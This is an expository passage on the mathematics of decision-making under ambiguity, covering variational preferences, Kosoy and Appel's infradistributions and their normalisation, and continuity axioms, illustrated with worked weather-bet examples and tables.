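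When there are several models, grounding each one's cost separately matters for choice. Suppose the adversary can use only the two forecasts, and the one with a 0.2 chance of rain carries a fixed cost of 0.1. The other forecast is still free, so the smallest cost overall is 0 and every sure payoff keeps its value. But the value of the bet on rain rises from 0.2 to 0.3, and the agent now prefers it to a sure 0.25. The fixed cost has made one model less relevant than the other. To detect this, a check on constant payoffs has to be applied to each model separately, because a sure $k$ is worth $k + 0.1$ under the 0.2 forecast but still $k$ for the whole set.

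The theory uses two rankings of acts, an approach that *Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2010) introduced for ordinary maxmin. The first ranking is incomplete and places one act above another only if the comparison holds under every model in $Q$. The second is complete and guides the agent's choices. Consistency requires the agent to follow the first ranking wherever that ranking applies. Caution requires the agent to choose a sure payoff over an uncertain act unless the first ranking places the act at least as high.

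The proof in the *Online Appendix for "Making Decisions under Model Misspecification"* uses constant preservation at several points. For each model $q$, the axioms produce a variational functional $I_q$ that preserves constants and has a unique grounded cost. The cost is unique because utility takes every real value. Certainty equivalents under the complete ranking give a second functional for the same single model. Both functionals preserve constants and give the same ranking, so they are equal.

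The proof then combines the models. Each $I_q(f)$ lies between the lowest and highest payoff of $f$, so the lowest of these values over $Q$ does too, and some sure payoff $k$ therefore has that value. Under every model, $f$ ranks at least as high as $k$, so consistency gives $I_Q(f) \geq k$. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, $f$ ranks below the sure payoff $k + \varepsilon$ under at least one model, so caution gives $I_Q(f) \leq k + \varepsilon$. Since $\varepsilon$ can be as small as we like, $I_Q(f) = k$.

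For a single trusted model, a further axiom ensures that the penalty is 0 only at the model itself, so the adversary incurs a positive penalty for any departure from it, however small. A distribution $p$ has zero penalty exactly when the agent never values an act above its expected payoff under $p$, so the axiom allows only the trusted model to have this property. This characterisation also requires unbounded utility.

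## Fixing the values of the worst and best payoffs

Under variational preferences, the adversary picks a probability distribution and adds a penalty term to the agent's value. Kosoy and Appel's inframeasures also let the distribution's total weight vary, so it may be 0.5 or 2 instead of 1. A sure payoff then no longer has the same expectation under every hypothesis, so constant preservation is not guaranteed. Kosoy and Appel instead impose endpoint normalisation, which fixes the values of the constants 0 and 1.

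### Scaled distributions with a guaranteed payoff

An a-measure is a pair $(\lambda\mu, b)$, where $\mu$ is a probability distribution, $\lambda \geq 0$ scales it, and $b \geq 0$ is a payoff the agent receives in any case. Kosoy and Appel added the two numbers so that an agent who rules out some possibilities can keep a record of what was at stake in them. Write $m$ for the scaled distribution $\lambda\mu$ and $m(f)$ for $\lambda E_\mu[f]$. The value of a payoff function $f$ over a set $B$ of such pairs is

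$$E_B(f) = \inf_{(m,b) \in B} \left( m(f) + b \right).$$

The infimum is the greatest lower bound, which equals the minimum whenever some pair reaches it. For now, payoffs lie between 0 and 1. If there are infinitely many states, the theory also assumes that they form a compact metric space and that payoff functions are continuous on it.

Let $\mu$ be a forecast with a 0.2 chance of rain and $\mu'$ a forecast with a 0.6 chance, and let $B$ contain $(0.5\mu, 0.2)$ and $(0.3\mu', 0.3)$. A bet on rain is worth $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.3$ under the first pair and $0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.48$ under the second, so its worst-case value is 0.3. A sure payoff of 0 is worth 0.2, and a sure payoff of 1 is worth 0.6.

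### Enlarging the set without changing any value

Many different sets give the same assignment of values to payoff functions. To get one standard set for each assignment, Kosoy and Appel add every pair that doesn't lower the infimum for any payoff function.

The first step is to add limit points to $B$. The number $m(f)+b$ varies continuously with the pair, so a limit of pairs in $B$ has a value no lower than the infimum over $B$. For example, if $B$ contains $(\mu, 1/n)$ for every positive whole number $n$, adding $(\mu, 0)$ turns the infimum over these pairs into a minimum without changing its value. The second step is to add mixtures. The value of a mixture of two pairs is the average of their values with the same weights, so it is never below the lower of the two.

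The remaining additions need pairs with negative weights. An sa-measure is a pair $(m,b)$ in which $m$ may give some states negative weight, provided that $b$ is at least the total size of the negative weights. This condition holds exactly when $m(f)+b$ is non-negative for every payoff function $f$ with values between 0 and 1, because the sum is smallest when $f$ is 1 wherever the weight is negative and 0 elsewhere, and it then equals $b$ minus the total size of the negative weights. Adding an sa-measure to a member of $B$ therefore never lowers its value for any such $f$. The upper completion of $B$ is the set of all pairs obtained by adding an sa-measure to a member of $B$.

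In the example, $(0.5\mu, 0.2)$ has weight 0.1 on rain and 0.4 on dry weather. Adding the sa-measure with weight −0.1 on rain and a guaranteed payoff of 0.1 gives weight 0 on rain, weight 0.4 on dry weather and a guaranteed payoff of 0.3. This replaces 0.1 times the rain payoff with a guaranteed 0.1, which cannot make the agent worse off because the rain payoff is at most 1. The result is an a-measure, but adding an a-measure to the original pair could not have produced it, because that never lowers a weight. Upper completion therefore needs signed measures.

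After these steps, adding any further pair would change the value of some payoff function. Suppose $M$ lies outside the completed set. The set is closed and convex, so some continuous linear functional $\varphi$ is lower at $M$ than anywhere in the set. $\varphi$ cannot be negative on any sa-measure, because any member of the set plus any positive multiple of that sa-measure is also in the set, and $\varphi$ would have no lower bound there. Every non-zero functional of this kind has the form $c\,(m(f)+b)$, with $c > 0$ and $f$ a payoff function between 0 and 1. The value of $f$ at a state $x$ is $\varphi$ applied to a unit weight on $x$ with no guaranteed payoff, divided by $\varphi(0,1)$. This is at least 0 because the unit weight is an sa-measure, and at most 1 because a weight of −1 on $x$ with a guaranteed payoff of 1 is also an sa-measure. For this $f$, the value of $M$ is less than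 $E_B(f)$, so adding $M$ to the set would lower $E_B(f)$. Two different completed sets must therefore assign different values to at least one payoff function.

### Minimal points

A minimal point of a set is a member that is not the sum of another member and a non-zero sa-measure. Kosoy and Appel prove that every member of a closed, non-empty set is a minimal point plus an sa-measure, possibly zero. The infimum over the set is therefore the infimum over its minimal points.

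Some minimal points are still redundant. In the ordinary hypothesis set where the chance of rain ranges from 0.2 to 0.6, the distribution with chance 0.4 is minimal, because subtracting any other member from it leaves a signed measure with a negative part and no guaranteed payoff to cover it. Removing this distribution changes no value, since it is a mixture of the distributions with chances 0.2 and 0.6.

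Kosoy and Appel require all minimal points to be a-measures. Without this requirement, the values may not be monotone, and fixing the endpoints may be impossible. Consider a single pair with weight −0.5 on rain, weight 0.5 on dry weather and a guaranteed payoff of 0.5. Under this pair, a sure 0 has value 0.5 and a bet on rain has value 0, although the bet never pays less. A sure 1 also has value 0.5, so rescaling cannot separate the two endpoints, even though the bet's value differs from theirs.

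An inframeasure is a non-empty, closed, convex, upper-complete set whose minimal points are a-measures and whose values vary uniformly continuously with the payoffs. An infradistribution is an inframeasure that also satisfies

$$E_B(0) = 0, \qquad E_B(1) = 1.$$

At payoff 0, the distribution contributes nothing, so $E_B(0)$ is the infimum of $b$ over the minimal points. At payoff 1, it contributes its full weight $\lambda$, so $E_B(1)$ is the infimum of $\lambda + b$ over the same points. Endpoint normalisation therefore requires that some minimal points have $b$ equal to or arbitrarily close to 0, and that the minimum of $\lambda + b$ is 1.

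On a graph against the sure payoff $k$, each minimal point gives a straight line $\lambda k + b$, which runs from height $b$ at $k = 0$ to height $\lambda + b$ at $k = 1$. The value of $k$ is the height of the lowest line there. Normalisation requires this lowest height to be 0 at $k = 0$ and 1 at $k = 1$. It places no upper limit on $\lambda$. For example, a line with $\lambda = 5$ and $b = 0$ is allowed if another line has height 1 at $k = 1$.

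### Deriving the rescaling

An inframeasure whose endpoints have other values needs a new scale. We want a positive multiple of $E_B$, plus a constant, that is 0 at the payoff 0 and 1 at the payoff 1. Subtracting $E_B(0)$ gives the first, and dividing by what remains at 1 gives the second:

$$E'(f) = \frac{E_B(f) - E_B(0)}{E_B(1) - E_B(0)}.$$

The same subtraction and division apply to every pair, so they can be carried inside the infimum. The map on pairs is

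$$(m, b) \mapsto \frac{1}{E_B(1) - E_B(0)}\,\bigl(m,\; b - E_B(0)\bigr).$$

Since $E_B(0)$ is the infimum of $b$ over the minimal points, subtracting it from $b$ leaves no minimal point with a negative $b$, and subtracting any more would make some $b$ negative. The map sends minimal points to minimal points and keeps the set closed, convex and upper-complete.

In the example, $E_B(0) = 0.2$ and $E_B(1) = 0.6$. Subtracting 0.2 from each $b$ and then dividing both entries of each pair by 0.4 turns $(0.5\mu, 0.2)$ into $(1.25\mu, 0)$ and $(0.3\mu', 0.3)$ into $(0.75\mu', 0.25)$.

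| Option | Value before | Under $(1.25\mu, 0)$ | Under $(0.75\mu', 0.25)$ | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Bet on rain | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| Bet on dry weather | 0.42 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Sure 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Sure 1 | 0.6 | 1.25 | 1 | 1 |

This rescaling keeps the options in the same order. Rescaling each pair separately to an ordinary probability distribution would change the order. The pairs would become $(\mu, 0)$ and $(\mu', 0)$, and the bet on dry weather would be worth 0.4, less than a sure 0.42. In the original set, the bet is worth 0.42 and a sure 0.42 is worth 0.41, so the agent prefers the bet.

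The scale matters when an agent mixes several hypotheses, because the value of the mixture is the average of their values, weighted by the prior. Suppose the prior weights the unscaled example and an ordinary probability distribution equally. Raising a certain payoff from 0 to 1 raises the first value by 0.4 and the second by 1. The first hypothesis therefore contributes 0.2 of the total rise of 0.7, or about 29 per cent, despite having half the prior weight. After rescaling, each contributes half. A mixture of normalised hypotheses is also normalised, because an average of zeros is 0 and an average of ones is 1.

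### When rescaling fails

The map divides by zero if $E_B(0) = E_B(1)$. Kosoy and Appel show that this happens exactly when the only minimal point is $(0, b)$, which has no distribution, only a guaranteed payoff of $b$.

To see why, take a minimal point with the smallest $\lambda + b$. This sum equals $E_B(1)$, which equals $E_B(0)$. Since $b$ is at least $E_B(0)$, $\lambda = 0$ and the point is $(0, b)$, with the lowest $b$ in the set. Any other a-measure in the set has at least this much guaranteed payoff, so it equals $(0, b)$ plus an a-measure and is not minimal.

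Here the adversary can hold the agent to $b$ whatever the agent chooses, so all options are worth the same. Adding the single pair $(0, 0.2)$ to the unscaled example produces this failure. The example's values were all at least 0.2 already, and the new pair caps them at 0.2. Kosoy and Appel compare the failure to conditioning an ordinary distribution on an event of probability 0, which leaves no weight to scale back up to 1.

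If we add $(0, 0.35)$ instead, we can still rescale the values, but some different payoffs get the same value. A sure 0 is still worth 0.2, and no value can exceed 0.35. After rescaling, the bet on rain is worth about 0.67, while the bet on dry weather, a sure 0.5 and a sure 1 are all worth 1.

### The same object as a functional

An infradistribution is determined by the values it assigns to payoff functions. Let $h$ be a functional on continuous payoff functions that take values between 0 and 1. Kosoy and Appel's duality theorem gives a one-to-one correspondence between infradistributions and functionals $h$ that are concave, monotone and uniformly continuous, with $h(0) = 0$ and $h(1) = 1$.

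A set $B$ defines the functional $h(f) = E_B(f)$. Each pair in $B$ gives a linear function of the payoffs plus a constant, and $h$ is concave because it is the infimum of these functions. Because the minimal points have no negative weights, $h$ is also monotone. If their $\lambda$ is at most $L$, then changing every payoff by at most $\varepsilon$ changes the value by at most $L\varepsilon$, so $h$ is Lipschitz. Uniform continuity is a weaker requirement, and uniform limits preserve it.

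In the other direction, we recover the set by collecting every pair that never undercuts $h$. For each signed measure $m$, the guaranteed payoff must satisfy

$$b \geq \sup_f \bigl( h(f) - m(f) \bigr).$$

The expression on the right is a version of the Legendre–Fenchel transform. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues' smallest cost has the same form, with $m$ restricted to probability distributions. Each pair describes a plane lying above the graph of $h$. A continuous concave function is the infimum of the planes above it, so the pairs determine $h$.

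The square root of an expected payoff, $h(f) = \sqrt{\mu(f)}$, satisfies the theorem's conditions but is not Lipschitz. Its minimal points are $(\lambda\mu, b)$ with $b = 1/(4\lambda)$, for every $\lambda \geq 1/2$. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, the guaranteed payoff $b$ approaches 0 but never reaches it. When $\lambda = 0.5$, $b$ is also 0.5, so $\lambda + b = 1$. Both endpoints are therefore fixed.

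An ordinary probability distribution corresponds to a linear, monotone functional that fixes 0 and 1. Infradistributions replace linearity with concavity. The two forms of normalisation coincide for linear functionals, since $h(k) = k\,h(1)$, but not in general for concave ones.

### A sure half valued at 1

The capped doubling rule, applied to a single distribution $\mu$, is

$$h(f) = \min(2\mu(f), 1).$$

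It satisfies the conditions of the duality theorem and is Lipschitz with constant 2. The corresponding set is the completion of the two pairs $(2\mu, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. The adversary can either double the gamble's payoffs or cancel the gamble and give the agent the best payoff. Cancelling is worse for the agent than doubling when the expected payoff is above 0.5. A sure payoff of 0.5 is worth 1, because both options give the agent 1.

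This agent violates certainty independence, the axiom that mixing two options with the same constant never changes their order. The agent is indifferent between a sure 1 and a sure 0.5. Mixing each equally with a sure 0 gives 0.5 and 0.25, which are worth 1 and 0.5, so the agent strictly prefers the first. The agent also violates the weak form of the axiom, because changing only the constant turns this strict preference into indifference. Mixing each equally with a sure 1 instead gives 1 and 0.75, which are both worth 1.

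Gilboa and Schmeidler's monotonicity axiom also fails, although the functional is monotone. Suppose rain has probability 0.5. One option pays 1 in rain, another pays 0.5 in rain, and both pay 0 if it stays dry. The agent is indifferent between a sure 1 and a sure 0.5, so the two options are equally good in each state and the axiom requires indifference between them. But their values are 1 and 0.5, so the agent is not indifferent. The functional is monotone in the utilities in each state, whereas the axiom depends on the agent's preferences between outcomes, and equally good outcomes can have different utilities.

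Less extreme infradistributions can also give a sure payoff a value different from the payoff itself. The rescaled weather example values a sure 0.5 at 0.625. Its values for sure payoffs are strictly increasing, so an economist could replace each value with the sure payoff that has that value. But the resulting functional may no longer be concave. For example, suppose one option pays 0.2 in rain and 0.8 if dry, and another pays 0.6 in rain and 1 if dry. Their sure equivalents are 0.464 and 0.76, which average 0.612, but an even mixture of the options has a sure equivalent of 0.6. Concavity requires at least 0.612. No set of a-measures can represent a functional that isn't concave, so this replacement would take the agent outside the theory.

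Failing to preserve constants also causes trouble when hypotheses describe several stages. Suppose one infradistribution covers today's weather and another covers tomorrow's, and a bet depends only on today's. Once today's weather is known, the bet's payoff is constant with respect to tomorrow's weather. If the rule for tomorrow is capped doubling, a payoff of 0.5 already won today gets a value of 1, so including tomorrow changes the bet's value even though the bet doesn't depend on it. Kosoy and Appel show that first-stage bets keep their original values if every second-stage infradistribution preserves constants.

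### Which infradistributions preserve constants

For payoffs between 0 and 1, an infradistribution preserves constants exactly when its set contains at least one ordinary probability distribution, a pair with $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 0$. Given such a pair, a sure $k$ is worth at most $k$, and concavity makes it worth at least $k$. Conversely, suppose a sure 0.5 is worth 0.5. Then some pair has $0.5\lambda + b = 0.5$. Every pair has $b \ge 0$ and $\lambda + b \ge 1$, and $0.5\lambda + b$ is the average of these two quantities. It can therefore equal 0.5 only if $b = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$.

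The capped doubling rule fails this test. The lowest guaranteed payoff $b$ that can accompany $\mu$ is the largest gap between $\min(2\mu(f), 1)$ and $\mu(f)$, which is 0.5. The set contains the pair $(\mu, 0.5)$ but no pair that combines a probability distribution with $b = 0$.

Kosoy and Appel study several stronger conditions on $h$, each of which has a counterpart in the minimal points:

| Property of $h$ | Equation | Minimal points |
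|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous | $h(af) = a\,h(f)$ for $a \geq 0$ | $b = 0$ |
| Constant-additive | $h(f + c) = h(f) + c$ | $\lambda = 1$ |
| Crisp | $h(af + c) = a\,h(f) + c$ for $a \geq 0$ | $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 0$ |

Once the endpoints are fixed, either homogeneity or constant additivity (also called translation invariance) puts an ordinary distribution in the set. Under homogeneity, every $b$ is 0, so the requirement on $\lambda + b$ makes the lowest $\lambda$ equal to 1. Under constant additivity, every $\lambda$ is 1 and the lowest $b$ is 0. The guaranteed payoff $b$ then acts as a variational cost, which is grounded because the value of 0 is fixed.

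A crisp infradistribution is an ordinary closed, convex set of probability distributions written in the notation of a-measures. The weather interval from 0.2 to 0.6 is crisp. Homogeneity implies crispness when combined with either constant additivity or the condition that no minimal point has $\lambda$ above 1. Kosoy and Appel regard crispness as the best behaved of these properties because added constants and common factors can be taken outside the expectation. With discounted rewards, for example, the agent can set aside what it has already earned and factor out the discount.

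A homogeneous valuation can preserve every constant between 0 and 1 without being constant additive. Let $\mu$ give rain a chance of 0.2, let $\nu$ give it a chance of 0.8, and take the pairs $(\mu, 0)$ and $(2\nu, 0)$. Every sure $k$ between 0 and 1 is worth $k$. An option that pays 0 in rain and 0.5 if dry is worth 0.2, the lower of 0.4 and 0.2. Adding a sure 0.5 to both payoffs raises its value by 0.7, to 0.9, the lower of 0.9 and 1.2.

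Weights above 1 are also harder to interpret. Kosoy and Appel suggest reading a $\lambda$ of 0.75 as a 0.25 chance that the gamble never takes place, but they have no comparable reading for a $\lambda$ of 2.

### Which payoffs to fix when there is no best or worst

Kosoy and Appel later let payoffs be any bounded real numbers. This makes several constructions work better, including distances between infradistributions and combining two hypotheses by intersecting their sets. Appel reported abandoning the old range after trying for a month to make such operations work with it.

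Upper completion becomes simpler too. A pair is now safe to add only if its value is at least 0 for every bounded payoff function, however large the gains or losses, so the only pairs that qualify are $(0, b)$ with $b \geq 0$. Exchanging a tenth of the rain payoff for a sure 0.1 can now hurt the agent, because the payoff in rain might be 5. Signed measures are no longer needed, and a minimal point is a pair whose guaranteed payoff cannot be lowered without taking the pair out of the set.

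When payoffs lie between 0 and 1, normalisation fixes the values of the worst and best options, much as one rescales a bounded utility function. It loses part of this justification when all bounded payoffs are allowed, because no option is then worst or best. Kosoy and Appel still consider it obvious that 0 should have value 0, but they describe giving 1 the value 1 as arbitrary. They mention two alternatives: giving −1 the value −1, or requiring the slope of $h$ at 0, as a sure payoff increases, to be 1. Appel had raised a similar doubt about payoffs from 0 upwards, where there is no more reason to give 1 the value 1 than to give 10 the value 10.

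The choices can differ considerably. Adding a third pair, $(2\nu, 0)$, to the rescaled weather example makes a sure payoff $k$ worth the lowest of $2k$, $1.25k$ and $0.75k + 0.25$. Sure payoffs of −1, 1 and 10 are then worth −2, 1 and 7.75, and the slope just above 0 is 1.25.

| What the rule fixes, besides 0 at 0 | Divide values by | Value of a sure 1 | Value of a sure −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 at 10 | 0.775 | 1.29 | −2.58 |
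| 1 at 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Slope of 1 at 0 | 1.25 | 0.8 | −1.6 |
| −1 at −1 | 2 | 0.5 | −1 |

An agent with only this hypothesis makes the same choices under all four rules, but the rule affects choices when the hypothesis is mixed with another. If the other hypothesis is an ordinary probability distribution, which all four rules leave unchanged, this hypothesis counts half as much when we fix −1 as when we fix 1. A prior weight therefore means little until the theorist has chosen a rule.

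The rules also fail in different cases. Consider $h(f) = \min(\mu(f), 0)$, which caps gains at 0 but counts losses in full. Payoffs 0 and 1 both have value 0, so the old rescaling divides by zero, even though the agent's choices still matter whenever losses are possible. The rule that uses the slope just above 0 fails too, because that slope is 0. Fixing the value of −1 works, since $h(-1)$ is already −1. The earlier result that rescaling fails only when the agent's choices don't matter therefore depends on payoffs lying between 0 and 1.

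Kosoy and Appel kept the old rule mostly for practical reasons. They had no replacement with better properties, though Appel thought one might yet emerge. In the earlier discussion of payoffs from 0 upwards, Appel recalled a candidate for another normalisation but had become convinced that it did not work for belief functions. He also said that the version with payoffs between 0 and 1 seemed to fit the internal logic of infradistributions better, and that he and Kosoy had changed their minds about three times on which upper completion to use. None of these reasons makes a payoff of 1 special on a scale with no upper limit.

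For constant-additive infradistributions, all the anchors agree, because $h(c) = c$ for every real $c$. On the unbounded scale, the converse also holds, because preserving every real constant forces every minimal point to have $\lambda = 1$. If a minimal point had $\lambda > 1$, then $h(c)$ would be less than $c$ for a large enough loss, and if it had $\lambda < 1$, the same would happen for a large enough gain. Kosoy and Appel assume constant-additivity when they chain infinitely many stages into a single hypothesis, so the choice of anchor doesn't affect that construction.

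## Continuity in payoffs and the closure of hypothesis sets

Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms and Kosoy and Appel's definition of an infradistribution both include a continuity condition. Without one, an option may have no sure equivalent, or a functional may give 0 and 1 the right values while its corresponding set gives them the wrong ones. Continuity also determines which limits a hypothesis set must contain, and therefore which distributions the adversary can use.

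### The Archimedean axiom

Gilboa and Schmeidler's continuity axiom, which economists call Archimedean, requires some mixture of $F$ and $K$ to be better than $H$ whenever $F \succ H \succ K$. This rules out outcomes so bad that the agent refuses even the smallest known chance of them.

An agent can violate this axiom and satisfy all the others. Suppose the agent whose chances of rain range from 0.2 to 0.6 compares lower expectations first, and breaks ties by the expected payoff at a chance of 0.4. A bet on rain has the same lower expectation as a sure 0.2, but the agent prefers the bet because its expected payoff at a chance of 0.4 is 0.4, which is more than 0.2. Mixing the bet with any amount of a sure 0 brings the lower expectation below 0.2, so no such mixture is better than a sure 0.2. The bet also has no sure equivalent, since it is better than a sure 0.2 and worse than any sure payoff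 above 0.2.

Once sure equivalents exist, the other axioms limit how fast values can change. Let $d$ be the largest difference between the payoffs of $f$ and $g$ in any state. Then $f$ never pays more than $g + d$, so monotonicity and translation invariance give

$$I(f) \leq I(g+d) = I(g) + d.$$

The same argument with $f$ and $g$ exchanged shows that their values differ by at most $d$, so the functional is Lipschitz with constant 1. Gilboa and Schmeidler use this bound to extend the functional from acts with finitely many outcomes to all bounded acts measurable with respect to the given family of events. The value of a step function within 0.01 of $f$ in every state determines the value of $f$ to within 0.01, and closer approximations leave only one possible value.

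### Reaching the minimum

Adding all the limit points of a hypothesis set to it does not change any worst-case values. With finitely many states, it also guarantees that the adversary has a best choice, because a closed set of distributions is then compact, meaning that every sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a member of the set.

With infinitely many states, the infimum of an option's expected payoffs may not be attained by any ordinary probability distribution. Let the states be the positive integers, let the hypothesis set contain the point mass on each integer, and consider an option that pays $1/n$ in state $n$. Its expected payoffs under these point masses are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so the infimum is 0. But every ordinary probability distribution over the integers gives a positive expectation, because it assigns positive probability to some integer and every integer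 has a positive payoff.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's priors can reach 0 because they need only be finitely additive, which means that probabilities must add up over two disjoint events but not over infinitely many. A finitely additive probability can give each integer probability 0 and still give the set of all integers probability 1. As Gilboa and Schmeidler recall, the finitely additive probabilities form a compact set in the weak* topology. Two probabilities are close in this topology if they give nearly the same expectations for a chosen finite list of bounded payoff functions. Each option's expected payoff is then a continuous function of the probability, so it reaches its minimum on every closed hypothesis set.

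Ghirardato and colleagues, who drop uncertainty aversion, also obtain a weak*-compact set, so it contains both the worst distribution, which the adversary would choose, and the most favourable one. For variational preferences, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues assume that the penalty on distributions is lower semicontinuous, meaning that it never jumps up at a limit point. Without this assumption, distributions with ever smaller penalties could approach one with a large penalty, and the adversary might have no best choice.

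### Monotone continuity

Obtaining compactness by allowing finitely additive probabilities can make the lower expectation discontinuous along increasing sequences of payoffs. One example is the set of all point masses on the integers, together with their mixtures and limits. A bet on the first $n$ integers pays nothing in state $n+1$, so its lower expectation is 0 for every $n$. The union of these events is the set of all integers, yet a bet on that set has lower expectation 1.

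Each point mass is countably additive, meaning that its probabilities add up even over an infinite sequence of disjoint events. For example, the point mass on 1,000 gives the first $n$ integers a probability of 1 once $n$ reaches 1,000. The jump occurs because no single $n$ is large enough for all the point masses.

An axiom called monotone continuity rules this out. It concerns sequences of events $A_1, A_2, \ldots$ in which each event contains the next and no state belongs to all of them. In its usual form, the axiom requires that if $F \succ G$, then for any fixed outcome $x$, the agent still prefers $F$ to $G$ after we replace the outcome of either act with $x$ on $A_n$, for large enough $n$.

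To apply this to a set of priors, let $F$ pay 1 for certain and $G$ pay $1-\varepsilon$ for certain, then change the payoff of $F$ to 0 on $A_n$. The worst-case value of the changed option is the lowest probability that any prior in the set gives to $A_n$ not occurring. By the axiom, this value exceeds $1-\varepsilon$ for some large enough $n$, so every prior gives that same $A_n$ a probability below $\varepsilon$.

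In *Monotone continuous multiple priors*, Chateauneuf, Maccheroni and colleagues (2005) gave conditions on preferences that hold exactly when all priors are countably additive and non-atomic. A prior is non-atomic if every event with positive probability contains an event with smaller positive probability. One of the conditions, monotone continuity, corresponds to countable additivity and, they also show, to weak compactness of the set of priors. Weak compactness lets the adversary reach the minimum without priors that are only finitely additive. In a working paper with the same title, Marinacci, Maccheroni and colleagues (2003) credit monotone continuity to Villegas and Arrow, who had studied it for a single prior.

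Monotone continuity holds in the following weather example. Let the state be the day of the next rain, and suppose that it rains each day independently with the same probability $p$, which is between 0.2 and 0.6. A bet that it rains within $n$ days is worth $1 - 0.8^n$, which is 0.67 for 5 days, 0.89 for 10 and 0.99 for 20. If we know only that $p$ is above 0 and at most 0.6, the bet is worth 0 for every $n$, because $p$ can be arbitrarily close to 0, even though rain still comes eventually with probability 1 under each $p$.

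When $p$ is at least 0.2, every distribution in the set gives each day at most three times its probability at $p = 0.2$. The distributions are therefore smooth in the sense used for robust bandits, with $\sigma = 1/3$. Any set of smooth distributions with a countably additive base satisfies monotone continuity, because each distribution gives an event at most $1/\sigma$ times its base probability.

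Amarante and Filiz (2004), in *Ambiguous Events and Maxmin Expected Utility*, use a similar fact when comparing definitions of an unambiguous event. Under the axioms that make all priors countably additive and non-atomic, the set of priors contains one whose probability-0 events have probability 0 under every other prior. They can therefore represent each prior by its density with respect to that one.

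Monotone continuity also restricts how an agent may treat rare catastrophes. Suppose an agent can choose between a sure 0.51 and a sure 0.5, and a catastrophe then reduces the first payoff to 0 on $A_n$. The agent must still prefer the first option once $A_n$ is remote enough, which here means that its highest probability in the agent's set is below about 0.02. The Archimedean axiom already requires a similar trade-off when the chance of catastrophe is known. The agent whose set contains every point mass on the integers accepts a small known chance of catastrophe but refuses the first option if the catastrophe occurs only beyond the first $n$ integers, however large $n$ is. Anyone who thinks this refusal is reasonable has grounds to reject monotone continuity but not the Archimedean axiom.

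### How a jump destroys normalisation

In inframeasure theory, a functional must be continuous for the set that represents it to keep the right endpoints. The simplest example has only one state, so that a payoff function is a number $x$ between 0 and 1, and a pair $(\lambda, b)$ gives it the value $\lambda x + b$. Let

$$h(0) = 0, \qquad h(x) = 1 \text{ for } x > 0.$$

This functional is monotone and fixes both endpoints. It is also concave, because a proper mixture of two different payoffs is positive and so has the highest possible value, 1.

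The set that should represent $h$ contains every pair with $\lambda x + b \geq h(x)$ for all $x$. At small positive $x$, this requires $\lambda x + b \geq 1$. Letting $x$ shrink to 0 gives $b \geq 1$, so every pair in the set guarantees at least 1. The only minimal point is $(0, 1)$, and the set values every payoff at 1:

$$E(0) = 1, \qquad \text{although } h(0) = 0.$$

Rescaling cannot repair this, because it would divide by $E(1) - E(0) = 0$.

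No other set can represent $h$. To give 0 the value 0, a set must contain a line $\lambda x + b$ with $b$ close to 0, but any such line is still close to 0 just to the right of 0, where $h$ is 1. With one state, such a functional can jump only at 0. Concavity rules out jumps between 0 and 1, and concavity and monotonicity together rule out a jump at 1.

This agent satisfies one common wording of the economists' continuity axiom but violates another. The Archimedean wording applies only to three options in strict order, and this agent recognises only two levels, so the axiom holds trivially. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues instead require the set of weights $\alpha$ for which $\alpha F + (1-\alpha)G$ is at least as good as $H$ to be closed, and likewise the set for which it is at most as good. If $F$ and $H$ are a sure 1 and $G$ is a sure 0, the first set contains every positive $\alpha$ but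 not 0, so it is not closed, and their wording excludes the jump.

### Steep functionals and bounded minimal points

Kosoy and Appel's definition requires uniform continuity, which means that for every tolerance $\varepsilon$ there is a $\delta$ such that changing each payoff by at most $\delta$ changes the value by at most $\varepsilon$. With one state, $h(x) = \sqrt{x}$ meets this condition but not the stricter Lipschitz condition, because its slope is infinite at 0.

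The minimal points of the representing set are the tangent lines to the curve. The tangent at $x = t$ has height

$$\sqrt{t} + \frac{x - t}{2\sqrt{t}} = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{t}}\,x + \frac{\sqrt{t}}{2},$$

so the minimal point has $\lambda = 1/(2\sqrt{t})$ and $b = \sqrt{t}/2$, for each $t$ above 0 and up to 1.

| Tangent at $t$ | Weight $\lambda$ | Guaranteed payoff $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
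| 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 0.05 |
| 0.0001 | 50 | 0.005 |

When the payoff is a sure 0, the adversary can always lower $b$ by choosing a larger $\lambda$, so $E(0) = 0$ is an infimum that no pair attains. This happens even though the set is closed, because the weights grow without limit and the pairs do not converge to any point in the set.

A further condition, bounded minimal points, prevents this by requiring all minimal points to lie in one compact set. Kosoy and Appel show that, when the minimal points are a-measures, this condition is equivalent to a common upper bound on their $\lambda$ values. Pairs whose values approach the infimum then have a limit in the set, and that limit attains the infimum. The condition corresponds to the functional being Lipschitz.

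Kosoy and Appel call the bound on $\lambda$ convenient but not essential, and regard uniform continuity as harder to drop. One reason is that Lipschitz functionals can converge to one that is not Lipschitz. For example, let $h_n(x) = \min(nx, \sqrt{x})$ for each positive integer $n$. Each $h_n$ is concave and monotone, fixes 0 and 1, and is Lipschitz with constant $n$. Its largest distance from $\sqrt{x}$ is $1/(4n)$, so the sequence converges uniformly to $\sqrt{x}$. If the definition required a bound on $\lambda$, the space of infradistributions would not contain this limit.

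An unbounded slope can also come from an ordinary prior over hypotheses. For $i = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$, suppose hypothesis $i$ values a sure $x$ at $\min(4^i x, 1)$ and has prior weight $2^{-i}$. Every hypothesis is normalised and Lipschitz. At payoffs of the form $x = 4^{-k}$, the mixture is worth $3\sqrt{x} - 2x$, so it is as steep near 0 as a square root. When Kosoy and Appel want mixtures of infinitely many hypotheses to keep the Lipschitz property, they therefore require the prior-weighted average of the bounds on $\lambda$ to be finite. Here that average is $\sum_i 2^{-i} 4^i$, which is infinite.

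### Which distributions count as close

The limits of a hypothesis set depend on the topology. Under total variation distance, two distributions are close if they give nearly the same probability to every event. Kosoy and Appel instead use the weak topology, in which distributions converge if the expected value of every bounded continuous payoff function converges.

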